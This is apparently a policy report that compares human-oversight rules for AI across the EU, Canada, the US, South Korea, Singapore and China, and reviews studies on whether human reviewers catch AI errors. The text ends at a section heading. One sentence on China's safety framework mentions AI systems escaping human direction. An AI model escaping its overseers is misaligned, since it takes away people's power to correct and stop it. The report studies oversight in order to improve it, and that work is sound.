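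The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But "principal basis" is narrower than Canada's test. If a clerk reads a fraud score alongside ten other documents, the Canadian directive applies because the score assisted the decision, while an American agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis.

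For high-impact AI, agencies must "ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Vought does not define "suitable". Separate requirements cover operator training and regular monitoring, including periodic human review where feasible. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

In a footnote, Vought addresses a problem that UNESCO's recommendation leaves open: some safety mechanisms, such as a car's emergency brake, have to act at once, so requiring a person to approve them would be impracticable. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it, but the oversight could be anticipatory or asynchronous.

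The memorandum requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has. A federal benefits office could therefore comply by using design B and opening its existing appeals to claimants whose cases the agent decided. Design C would be harder to defend, because an appeal comes after the decision and the memorandum separately requires oversight and intervention.

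An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A benefits office might try to use the second ground to avoid human review when a large backlog is delaying payments that people live on. The officer must confirm each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt under certain conditions.

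Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Canada's directive sets out no consequence this strong and leaves sanctions to the Treasury Board's judgment.

The memorandum governs only the agencies' own use of AI. As Vought points out, it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue under the memorandum when an agency fails to provide the human review it describes, although other laws may give a right to appeal. It doesn't cover state benefits offices unless they act on behalf of a federal agency. It also excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices.

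The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use by agencies and companies, treats oversight mainly as a question of roles. Under it, organisations should define who is responsible for overseeing a system, distinguish that role from others, and document and assess how the oversight works. The framework recognises arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous and does not recommend one for every case. The benefits office could follow this part of the framework with design A, B or C if it had assigned the roles clearly and had good reasons for its choice.

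### Human judgment over the use of force

For military systems, Vought refers agencies to separate policies, including the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive's 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though it is often read that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Requiring approval for every shot would rule out such weapons. The human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides whether to activate the weapon, where, for how long and against what kind of target.

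When a ship faces a volley of missiles, the crew may have only seconds to respond, so the captain might switch on a defence system that fires at the missiles by itself. The captain would then have exercised judgment over the use of force without choosing any individual target, which is much closer to anticipatory oversight than to a human in the loop. The same amount of judgment might be far from appropriate for a weapon that searches for vehicles on land over several hours, because civilians could drive into the area after the commander's decision.

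The requirement therefore depends mostly on how "appropriate" is interpreted, since the directive sets no fixed level. The directive relies partly on procedure, requiring senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, with exceptions for some defensive systems that a person supervises. It binds the Defense Department but gives no rights to people outside it. It also leaves more room for delegation than UNESCO's principle that, as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI.

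### South Korea: a duty on businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 (*AI Basic Act Update*, by the law firm Shin & Kim, 2026). Article 34 requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, to ensure "human management and supervision" of it (translation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, 2025). These businesses must also manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users and keep records of what they have done.

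The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the duty slightly differently, as requiring a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Under either wording, the Act seems to require that people oversee the system, not that they approve each decision. Appointing a supervisor who can stop the system would be a natural way to comply. A company that only collected complaints would find it harder to argue that anyone was managing or supervising its AI.

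The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (translated in 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) defines high-impact AI by area of use, much as the EU does. The areas include assessing pupils and certain decisions about public services. The government can add others by decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The benefits agent would probably fall under the entry on public services.

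It is less clear who would have to supervise the AI. The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note on the Act and the content industry, divides into two groups. The first develops AI and provides it to others, and the second uses that AI to offer its own AI products or services. Someone who only uses AI output in their own work is a user, not an operator. The note's example is making video content with OpenAI's Sora.

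If the benefits office built a claims service on another company's model, it might be an operator. If it bought a finished agent and used the results in its own decisions, it could argue that it was only a user. The supplier would then have the duty to supervise, though it has no staff in the office and may not see individual claims. The EU avoids this gap by separately requiring the deployer to appoint competent overseers.

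A government guideline on the duties of high-impact operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, has a separate section on human management and supervision. It also provides a form for the required records, a checklist and an example from recruitment. It gives companies more practical help than Article 34 alone, and more than the Commission has so far given EU deployers.

The duty is binding, but companies should not face administrative fines before late January 2027, because the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year. Even then, the Act does not let the ministry fine a company directly for poor supervision. The ministry would first have to order the company to correct the problem, and could fine it for disobeying the order.

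Parliament has already amended the Act once. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the draft rules for carrying out the amendment, reports that the amendment took effect in January and July 2026. The changes the note describes include promoting AI in the public sector, reorganising the national strategy committee and supporting specialist staff. These may bring more AI into offices like the one in the example, but they do not set rules for supervising it.

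In August 2026 the government also published national AI ethics principles, the *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). The preface lists excessive dependence on AI and weaker human autonomy among the problems that have come with wider use. This concern is broader than Article 34's, because people can lose the habit of deciding for themselves even when a system is safe and well supervised.

### Singapore: checkpoints for agents

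Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is the only national text compared here that deals specifically with agents. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and existing laws still apply.

The framework asks organisations to "make humans meaningfully accountable" for what agents do. Before that, it asks them to limit the risk by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's access to tools and data. They should then define checkpoints at which the agent needs a person's approval, for example when an action is high-stakes or hard to reverse, or when behaviour is unusual.

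At the benefits office, the agent could open an application and look up tax records without asking anyone. It might have to stop before writing to an employer, because the letter would reveal that an employee has claimed benefits, and nobody can unsend it. It might also have to stop before rejecting a claim, or if it tried to open the records of someone who had not applied.

Singapore's checkpoints put a person in the loop for chosen actions, while the agent does the rest within limits set in advance. Canada's directive has similar "intervention points", but ties them to a decision and a department's risk score. Singapore's checkpoints can apply to any action along the way, even if the final decision is harmless. For example, an agent that approved every claim correctly could still cause damage by deleting the records it had used.

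The framework also divides responsibility within the organisation among those who decide to use the agent, those who build and run it, those who keep it secure and those who work with it. It says contracts should specify what outside developers and suppliers must do. The organisation remains accountable for its agent. Because people who approve an agent's actions can be prone to automation bias, the framework recommends training them and checking that their oversight stays effective.

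The framework is voluntary, so a company would not break any law by ignoring it. The framework could still matter in a dispute, for instance if a customer argued that a careful company would have required approval before letting an agent make a large payment.

### China: what does "control" mean?

Chinese policy documents tend to refer to keeping AI under human control. An expert committee set up by the government issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. Under the norms, people should have full power to make their own decisions and should be able to choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time and stop an AI system's operation at any time. The norms link these powers to keeping AI under human control at all times, and state that humans bear ultimate responsibility.

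So "control" here covers several things that other countries treat separately. Being able to refuse a service protects the person who would otherwise have to use it. The power to stop a system applies to the whole process, like the supervisor's power in design B. The norms don't specify who should hold each power. A claimant could reasonably expect to leave a conversation with the office's chatbot, but presumably not to switch off the agent for 2,000 other people. The norms also don't require a person to approve each decision.

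China's national standards committee for cybersecurity uses a wider sense of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The first version advised users in important sectors not to depend entirely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch to people or conventional systems after an accident. Like the OECD's call for safe decommissioning, this advice requires more than a way to stop the system. The revision added a principle on preventing loss of control, including cases where AI systems escape human direction altogether.

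Neither the ethical norms nor the safety framework is binding law, but Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, is. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Article 24 is similar to Article 22 of the GDPR, except that under the Chinese law the person has to invoke the right.

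### The Shenzhen talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is similar to the wording of the 2021 norms.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

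Without a text, it is hard to tell what either side accepted. A human can be "involved" in a military decision by approving each target, watching with the power to stop an attack, or switching on a weapon an hour earlier. On a loose reading, the captain in the missile example would count as involved and the Defense Department could keep its present directive, but on a strict reading the same defence system might violate the agreement. China could likewise describe a weapon as under human control because an officer was able to deactivate it.

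An earlier agreement was narrower but clearer. After President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House reported that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is rare and slow enough for a person to make it directly. The Shenzhen agreement's term, "military decisions", could include anything from launching an attack to routing a supply truck, and nobody has said publicly which decisions it covers.

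The five countries' main rules compare as follows:

| Country | What people must be able to do | Who must arrange it | Is it binding? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Federal departments | Yes, but claimants can't enforce it | Applied since 2019, last revised in 2025 |
| United States | Oversee and intervene as "suitable", and review appeals; for weapons, exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Federal agencies; the Defense Department for weapons | Yes, within government | Deadline for civilian agencies passed in April 2026; weapons directive dates from 2023 |
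| South Korea | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | AI business operators | Yes, by statute | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| Singapore | Approve an agent's actions at checkpoints | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Published in January 2026 |
| China | Refuse, leave or stop an AI system | Developers, providers and users of AI | No, apart from the separate right to refuse some automated decisions | Norms date from 2021; safety framework revised in 2025 |

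## Where do the definitions conflict?

The definitions of human oversight rarely contradict one another. The benefits office could comply with the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR, the UNESCO and OECD recommendations and Canada's directive all at once. But an office that complies with one may still fail to meet another, and adding a person to a decision can take rights away from the claimant.

### Three ways for rules to differ

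Someone who calls two rules incompatible could mean any of these things:

- Contradiction: no system can satisfy both rules. A rule that a person must approve every payment would contradict a rule that payments must go out within a second.
- Independence: a system can satisfy one rule without satisfying the other. A car can have valid insurance and bad brakes.
- Interaction: satisfying one rule changes whether the other applies. A landlord who replaces a gas boiler to comply with a climate rule no longer needs a gas safety inspection.

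Only lawmakers can remove a contradiction between rules, but a deployer can satisfy independent rules by taking extra steps. Interactions between rules are easy to miss because someone can lose protection even when nobody breaks a rule.

People can also disagree about a word while the duties remain compatible. The 2023 version of Canada's directive puts its requirement for a final human decision under the heading "Human-in-the-loop for decisions". Baum and Laux would say that the clerk who makes those decisions is not necessarily an overseer, but an office can follow the directive without settling whether the clerk is one.

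### Three designs, five sets of rules

The table below assumes favourable conditions. The clerk in design A has time to study each file, the supervisor in design B has training and authority, and the law makes the office liable for the agent's mistakes. Claimants receive useful reasons in all three designs. The AI Act's postponed duties already apply, no statute authorises automated benefit decisions, and the agent is at Canada's Level III. (Canada's directive does not mention agents, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers that it may extend to them.)

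| | Design A: a clerk approves every decision | Design B: a supervisor watches and can halt the agent | Design C: nobody watches, but claimants can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly. The clerk can reject an output, but someone must also monitor the agent and be able to stop it. | Yes. The supervisor has the powers and preparation that the articles require. | No. The office has assigned nobody to oversee the agent. |
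| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes. A person takes a real part in each decision, so the article's restrictions do not apply. | No. The agent decides alone unless the supervisor steps in, and no statute allows this. | No. The appeal comes after an automated decision that no statute allows. |
| UNESCO | Partly. A person decides the cases that are hard to reverse, but claimants have no reviewer to write to. | Partly. The office is responsible, but nobody has to decide the hard-to-reverse cases or hear from claimants. | Partly. Claimants have a reviewer, but the review may come after an eviction. |
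| OECD | Probably, if the office can also shut the agent down safely. | Probably. The supervisor can override the agent and halt it. | Possibly. An automatic emergency stop might be enough. |
| Canada, Level III | Partly. A person makes the final decision, but the office may also need earlier intervention points. | No. The agent makes the final decision. | No. A person decides only if the claimant appeals. |

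No design gets a clear yes in every row, but the rules do not contradict each other here, because meeting one does not require breaking another. Design A lacks the supervisor required by the AI Act and the reviewer called for by UNESCO's recommendation. The office could add both without breaching any of the other texts.

### Responsible, but not watching

A company can satisfy UNESCO's rule that someone must always be answerable for its AI even if nobody watches the AI. But if the company used an AI agent for hiring and assigned nobody to oversee the agent, it would breach Article 26 of the EU AI Act.

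A company that pays for its mistakes has a financial reason to supervise its AI agent only if enough customers complain. For example, an online shop's agent might wrongly refuse 100 refunds of €20 a day. If every customer insists on payment, the mistakes cost the shop €2,000 a day and a supervisor is worth hiring. If only five insist, the mistakes cost €100 a day, which is probably less than the supervisor's wages.

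Supervision doesn't guarantee clear responsibility for errors either. An attentive supervisor may catch most of them, while the office and its software supplier each have a contract that makes the other responsible for the rest.

### A stop button is not a decision

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how to enforce oversight duties, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Suppose the supervisor in design B notices at noon that the agent has been counting holiday pay as regular income, and halts it. Article 14 is meant to make this possible. At Canada's Level III, however, every decision the office sent out that morning would already have breached the directive, including the correct ones, because no person had made them.

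A system may also satisfy the Canadian rule on final decisions but not Article 14, for example if a clerk signs every decision but cannot halt the agent. If the clerk notices the mistake about holiday pay, they can refuse to sign, but the agent will keep writing to employers. The clerk therefore lacks the power to intervene or stop the system, which Article 14 normally requires.

### How adding a clerk can remove rights

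Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan without human involvement, and the bank relies on the contract exception in Article 22. The applicant can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the refusal. If an employee instead studies each application and makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the applicant doesn't have those rights under it.

For the applicant, a human decision at the start does not fully replace a human review at the end, because the employee decides from the file, while Article 22 lets the applicant add to it. Even a careful clerk at the benefits office might miss holiday pay that only the claimant can explain.

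Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that rules limited to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. They see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. They go too far in suggesting that people have no protection under the GDPR once a human is involved. The rights to see and correct personal data remain, and a benefits claimant can usually still bring an ordinary appeal. A refused borrower may have no such appeal, and so has more to lose when the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

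In principle, Article 22 still covers a decision that a clerk approved carelessly. But a claimant who receives a letter with a clerk's name on it can't tell how long the clerk spent on the file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The claimant's rights therefore depend on a fact that usually only the office knows.

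Complying with the AI Act does not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it doesn't always, because in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice looked at the whole process, including how strongly the lender relied on the score. The office could train its clerks to recognise automation bias, as the AI Act envisages, and still be taking automated decisions if they nearly always followed the agent. The two views are compatible, since oversight can take some decisions outside Article 22 but not others.

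The two laws also divide responsibility differently. The AI Act gives the provider duties concerning automation bias, but under the GDPR the deployer normally answers for how it processes personal data. If clerks trust the agent too readily because the supplier's screen puts a green tick beside every recommendation, the office may have to answer under the GDPR for a design it didn't choose. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. IAPP's *A sneak peek into upcoming guidelines on GDPR AI Act interplay* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the two bodies could adopt a final version by the end of the year.

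Human involvement can also affect whether the AI Act's oversight duties apply. Software that compares clerks' finished decisions with earlier patterns can fall outside the high-risk category if it isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that clerks may defer to such software anyway, and that the provider assesses for itself whether the exception applies. If it does, the software is exempt from all of Article 14, including the provision on automation bias. Software that profiles people cannot use the exception, which limits the problem at a benefits office.

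Canada's directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Adding an officer therefore adds a safeguard without removing another, as it can under Article 22. At Level III, for example, the office must give a refused claimant a meaningful explanation even if an officer made the decision.

### Can a supervisor protect people better than a clerk?

Baum and Laux think so, at least in some cases. A clerk can click "approve" without reading, but an overseer in their sense must be prepared to intervene. A well-run version of design B may therefore prevent more harm than a careless version of design A.

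Baum and Laux compare a good supervisor with a bad clerk. Unlike a good supervisor, a good clerk examines every file and can catch an error that affects only one family. The supervisor is better placed to notice that rejections have suddenly doubled. Baum and Laux also compare the AI Act with the bare wording of Article 22, which regulators already interpret as requiring more than a token approval. They show that a person's place in the process does not guarantee protection, but they do not show that a supervisor is generally the better choice.

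Moving a person from in the loop, where they make the decisions, to on the loop, where they supervise a system that makes them, can make the work harder. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which automation leaves people with the most demanding part of a job while giving them less practice at it. For example, a supervisor who no longer decides claims has to stay alert all day and may gradually forget how to decide one.

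For both roles, much depends on whether the person can judge independently of the system. Baum and Laux call human and machine "complementary" if the person could in principle form the same judgment by other means, and "hybrid" if the judgment depends on how the system presents the world. In one of their examples, a doctor who has long overseen a warning system in intensive care has learned to see danger in the system's terms, and still does so when overruling it. Hybrid judgment can be valuable, as when a surgeon sees hidden tissue through an augmented-reality display, but it is a weaker check on the system.

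At the benefits office, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has no basis for disagreeing with it, even with full authority to reject it. The clerk also needs to be able to open the tax records and work out the household's income. Access to the original records may therefore matter more than whether the clerk is in or on the loop.

### One person in both roles

Offices with few staff may want the clerk who approves decisions to oversee the agent as well. None of the five texts forbids this, though Baum and Laux see a conflict in it. Suppose the clerk has approved 300 decisions this week and then suspects that the agent miscounts holiday pay. Reporting the problem means admitting to approving wrong decisions, and halting the agent creates a backlog that the same clerk must clear.

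Gaube and colleagues separate a "task layer", where people and software do the work, from an "oversight layer" that monitors it. The clerk in design A belongs to the task layer, so an overseer would monitor the clerk as well as the agent. The overseer might find, for example, that the agent works well but clerks overrule it whenever a claimant has a foreign name.

The independent overseer that Baum and Laux suggest could be part of a multi-level structure, which Gaube and colleagues also describe. The clerk could correct individual decisions in real time, while an analyst looked for patterns across thousands of them and a compliance officer checked that the office followed the law. The analyst would have no stake in the clerk's earlier approvals. But a wrongful rejection that the clerk missed would still go out, because the analyst would see it only later, as one case among many. Baum and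 Laux accept that their remedies reduce the tension but do not remove it.

### Must some decisions have a human author?

So far, the comparison between clerk and supervisor has been about which of them prevents more harm. Another view is that a human must make certain decisions, however accurate the machine is. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) whether the benchmark for human involvement should be decision quality and error rates or "something else entirely".

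The case for authorship is that taking away a family's home or a child is something people do to one another, so the person affected should be able to demand reasons from whoever decided. An agent can list reasons, but on this view nobody has weighed them or takes responsibility for the result. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule. Its system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", and the final decision belongs to a person who can be asked to explain it. The paper's reason is partly practical, since a mistake can deprive someone of aid, and it does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

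*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Article 22 is nicknamed "the Kafka provision". In Kafka's *The Trial*, a man never learns the charge against him or reaches anyone who can explain it, even though everyone who works for the court is human. Having a human make the decision helps only if the person affected can get an answer.

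The main objection to requiring human authors is that they may make more errors. Suppose the agent would get 40 of the day's 2,000 decisions wrong and clerks would get 80 wrong. Requiring human authors would then give 40 more people a wrong decision every day, and some of them would lose money they need for rent. Most would probably prefer a correct decision from a machine. Schwemer and Koivisto also question the assumption that people are inherently more trustworthy than machines, since it can protect bad practices merely because humans carry them out.

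It is also unclear who authors an official decision. When a law sets a minimum age of 18, parliament has made the choice and the official only checks a date of birth. Having an official do this by hand would add little. The case for a human author is stronger when the decision requires judgment, such as whether a parent's illness excuses a missed deadline. Human authorship also requires more than a signature, because an official who approves a decision without thinking is not its author.

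Authorship therefore seems a good reason to have people make decisions that are grave and need judgment, but it does not support a human decision on every claim. *AllotNet*'s rule offers the benefits office a compromise. If the agent approved 1,500 claims a day and clerks decided the 500 it would have refused, every refusal would have a human author. The office would have to count any payment lower than the claimant requested as a refusal. Otherwise, the agent could approve tiny amounts without a clerk's involvement.

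The compromise would not satisfy all five texts. Canada's Level III requires a person to make the final decision on approvals as well as refusals. Granting a benefit also has a legal effect, so under Article 22 the office would still need a statute authorizing the 1,500 automated approvals.

### What if the office does everything?

To meet all the requirements, the office could start with design A and give clerks enough time and their own access to the records. A clerk would confirm the household's income before the agent worked out the payment, and a clerk would make the final decision. A trained supervisor who does not decide claims would monitor the agent and be able to halt it safely. Claimants would receive reasons for the decision and could write to a named official who had not handled their case. The law would make the office liable, and a minister would decide which types of claim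 the agent may work on.

The gaps between independent rules would then disappear, but the office would have to pay for clerks, a supervisor and reviewers as well as the agent. A claim that the agent could process in a minute might wait days for a clerk. The EDPS cites a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining people and algorithms can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which slow humans delay fast software and human bias makes it less consistent. More employees would also read claimants' health and income records.

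Adding people may even weaken each check. A clerk who knows that a supervisor is watching and that claimants can appeal may take less care, even though the supervisor does not read individual files and the appeal reviewer sees only contested ones. The office would need to tell each of the three which errors nobody else will look for.

Claimants still could not rely on Article 22, because clerks made the decisions. The office could voluntarily promise them the same rights, but it could withdraw that promise when money was short. A national law that gave everyone those rights, whoever made the decision, would be more secure.

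A true contradiction could still arise when a person has no time to decide. For example, a law requiring cars to brake automatically before a collision would contradict the most literal reading of paragraph 26 of UNESCO's recommendation. A carmaker would follow the law because the recommendation isn't binding, but adding staff would not allow it to comply with both rules as written.

The office would also still have to decide whether its clerks are there to prevent errors or to make the serious decisions themselves. To prevent errors, they should spend their time where they would find the most, perhaps on cases with unclear incomes and a random sample of approvals. To make the serious decisions, they should spend it on families who could lose their homes, even if the agent is almost never wrong about them. A larger budget makes this choice easier, but an office with a limited number of clerks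 still has to make it.

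## Do human overseers catch the errors they are meant to catch?

A benefits office that employs clerks to prevent errors needs them to notice when the software is wrong. Research on people who review software's decisions suggests that they often don't, and that they also overturn correct decisions. In some lending studies, reviewers did improve the results, mainly when they had information the software lacked or could see that its reasoning didn't fit the case.

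### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. For a reviewer, overturning a wrong decision is a hit, letting it stand is a miss, and overturning a correct decision is a false alarm.

Suppose the benefits agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A clerk catches half of the errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct decisions. The clerk fixes 10 errors and creates 49 new ones, so claimants end up with 59 wrong decisions instead of 20.

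This clerk is right about 95% of the correct decisions, which sounds good. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

hit rate × wrong decisions > false alarm rate × correct decisions

A clerk who catches half of the errors must therefore overturn no more than about 1% of the correct decisions to avoid making things worse. The result changes with the clerk's skill as follows, with numbers rounded:

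| Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 51 |
| 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 18 | 5 | 7 |

The original clerk would be useful if the agent were less accurate. If the agent got 200 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the clerk would fix 100 errors and create 40, leaving 140. At these rates, the clerk breaks even when the agent gets about 9% of its decisions wrong. If an office buys a more accurate agent, its clerks may therefore start to create more errors than they fix, even though they work as well as before.

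This count treats all errors as equally bad. If all 1,000 decisions were rejections, each hit would give a family money it was entitled to, and each false alarm would pay someone who didn't qualify. An office that considered a wrongful rejection five times as bad as a wrongful payment would still be slightly better off with this clerk.

### Skill and suspicion

How often a reviewer catches errors and raises false alarms depends on sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and on the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before overturning a decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that act as overseers, points out that an accuracy score alone cannot separate the two. A reviewer's accuracy may change because they see errors better or because they have become more suspicious.

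Researchers write sensitivity as d′ and calculate it like this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the clerk in the example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.64.

Telling this clerk to be more cautious would hardly help. In the standard model, where the two bell curves have the same width, a clerk with a d′ of 1.64 who overturned only one correct decision in 1,000 would catch about 7% of the errors, fixing one or two and creating one. No other criterion would do much better. A clerk with a d′ of 3 and a well-chosen criterion would leave about 11 wrong decisions.

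The office could also ask a second clerk to check the 59 decisions the first wants to overturn. If the second clerk were equally skilled and judged independently, they would confirm about 5 of the 10 hits but only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms, leaving 17 or 18 wrong decisions. The benefit would shrink if both clerks read the same misleading summary, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

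The design of the software can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies miss this shift if they report only accuracy or how often people agree with an AI. It found that when a system helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they kept roughly the criterion they would have had without AI.

All these calculations require knowing which decisions were wrong. That is easy when the agent has misread a payslip, but it is much harder to tell whether a hiring decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an overseer would have to accept the provider's idea of fairness, and they conclude that for now only expert testimony can prove automation bias.

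### Green's review of 41 policies

Laws usually require human review without evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or adopted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14, including Canada's directive, emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

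Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three groups calls for. Some reviewers trust the software too much. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

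The London officers showed automation bias, which can take two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A benefits clerk might overlook a missing payslip because the agent didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The clerk might accept the agent's figure for a household's income even though the payslip in the file shows a different amount.

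Better software may make reviewers less attentive. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to concentrate as the AI improves, so they can get worse results with a good AI than with a mediocre one. Dell'Acqua tested this in a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs.

Green's review does not combine the studies statistically, so it can't show how often reviewers fail. It also reports an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors. The review covers only people who judge a particular prediction or decision when the algorithm produces it, so its conclusions may not apply to a team that reads the benefits agent's logs each week.

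### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

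The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well on the addition task or repaid more of the loan.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Participants who decided without AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

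Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, which for nationality meant favouring their compatriots. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A person can evidently reject much of an AI's advice and still accept the part that discriminates.

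The experiment cannot show what share of errors overseers catch, because no single choice between two applicants was clearly discriminatory. Participants also earned money for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination, and might have behaved differently if prevention had been their job.

In an American experiment, people followed biased recommendations much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants screen CVs for 16 occupations and analysed 1,526 of their trials. In each trial, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias.

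Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when the AI gave no recommendations or balanced ones. When it recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, 90% of participants' selections had a white majority. When it recommended only non-white candidates, the figure fell to 9%. Even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

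These participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers did not tell them to look for bias. The four main candidates were similarly qualified, so following the AI rarely meant choosing someone worse. This may help explain why people followed it more than they did in Italy and Germany. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how recommendations influence people in ordinary use than of how they influence trained overseers looking for discrimination.

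### When loan officers improved the results

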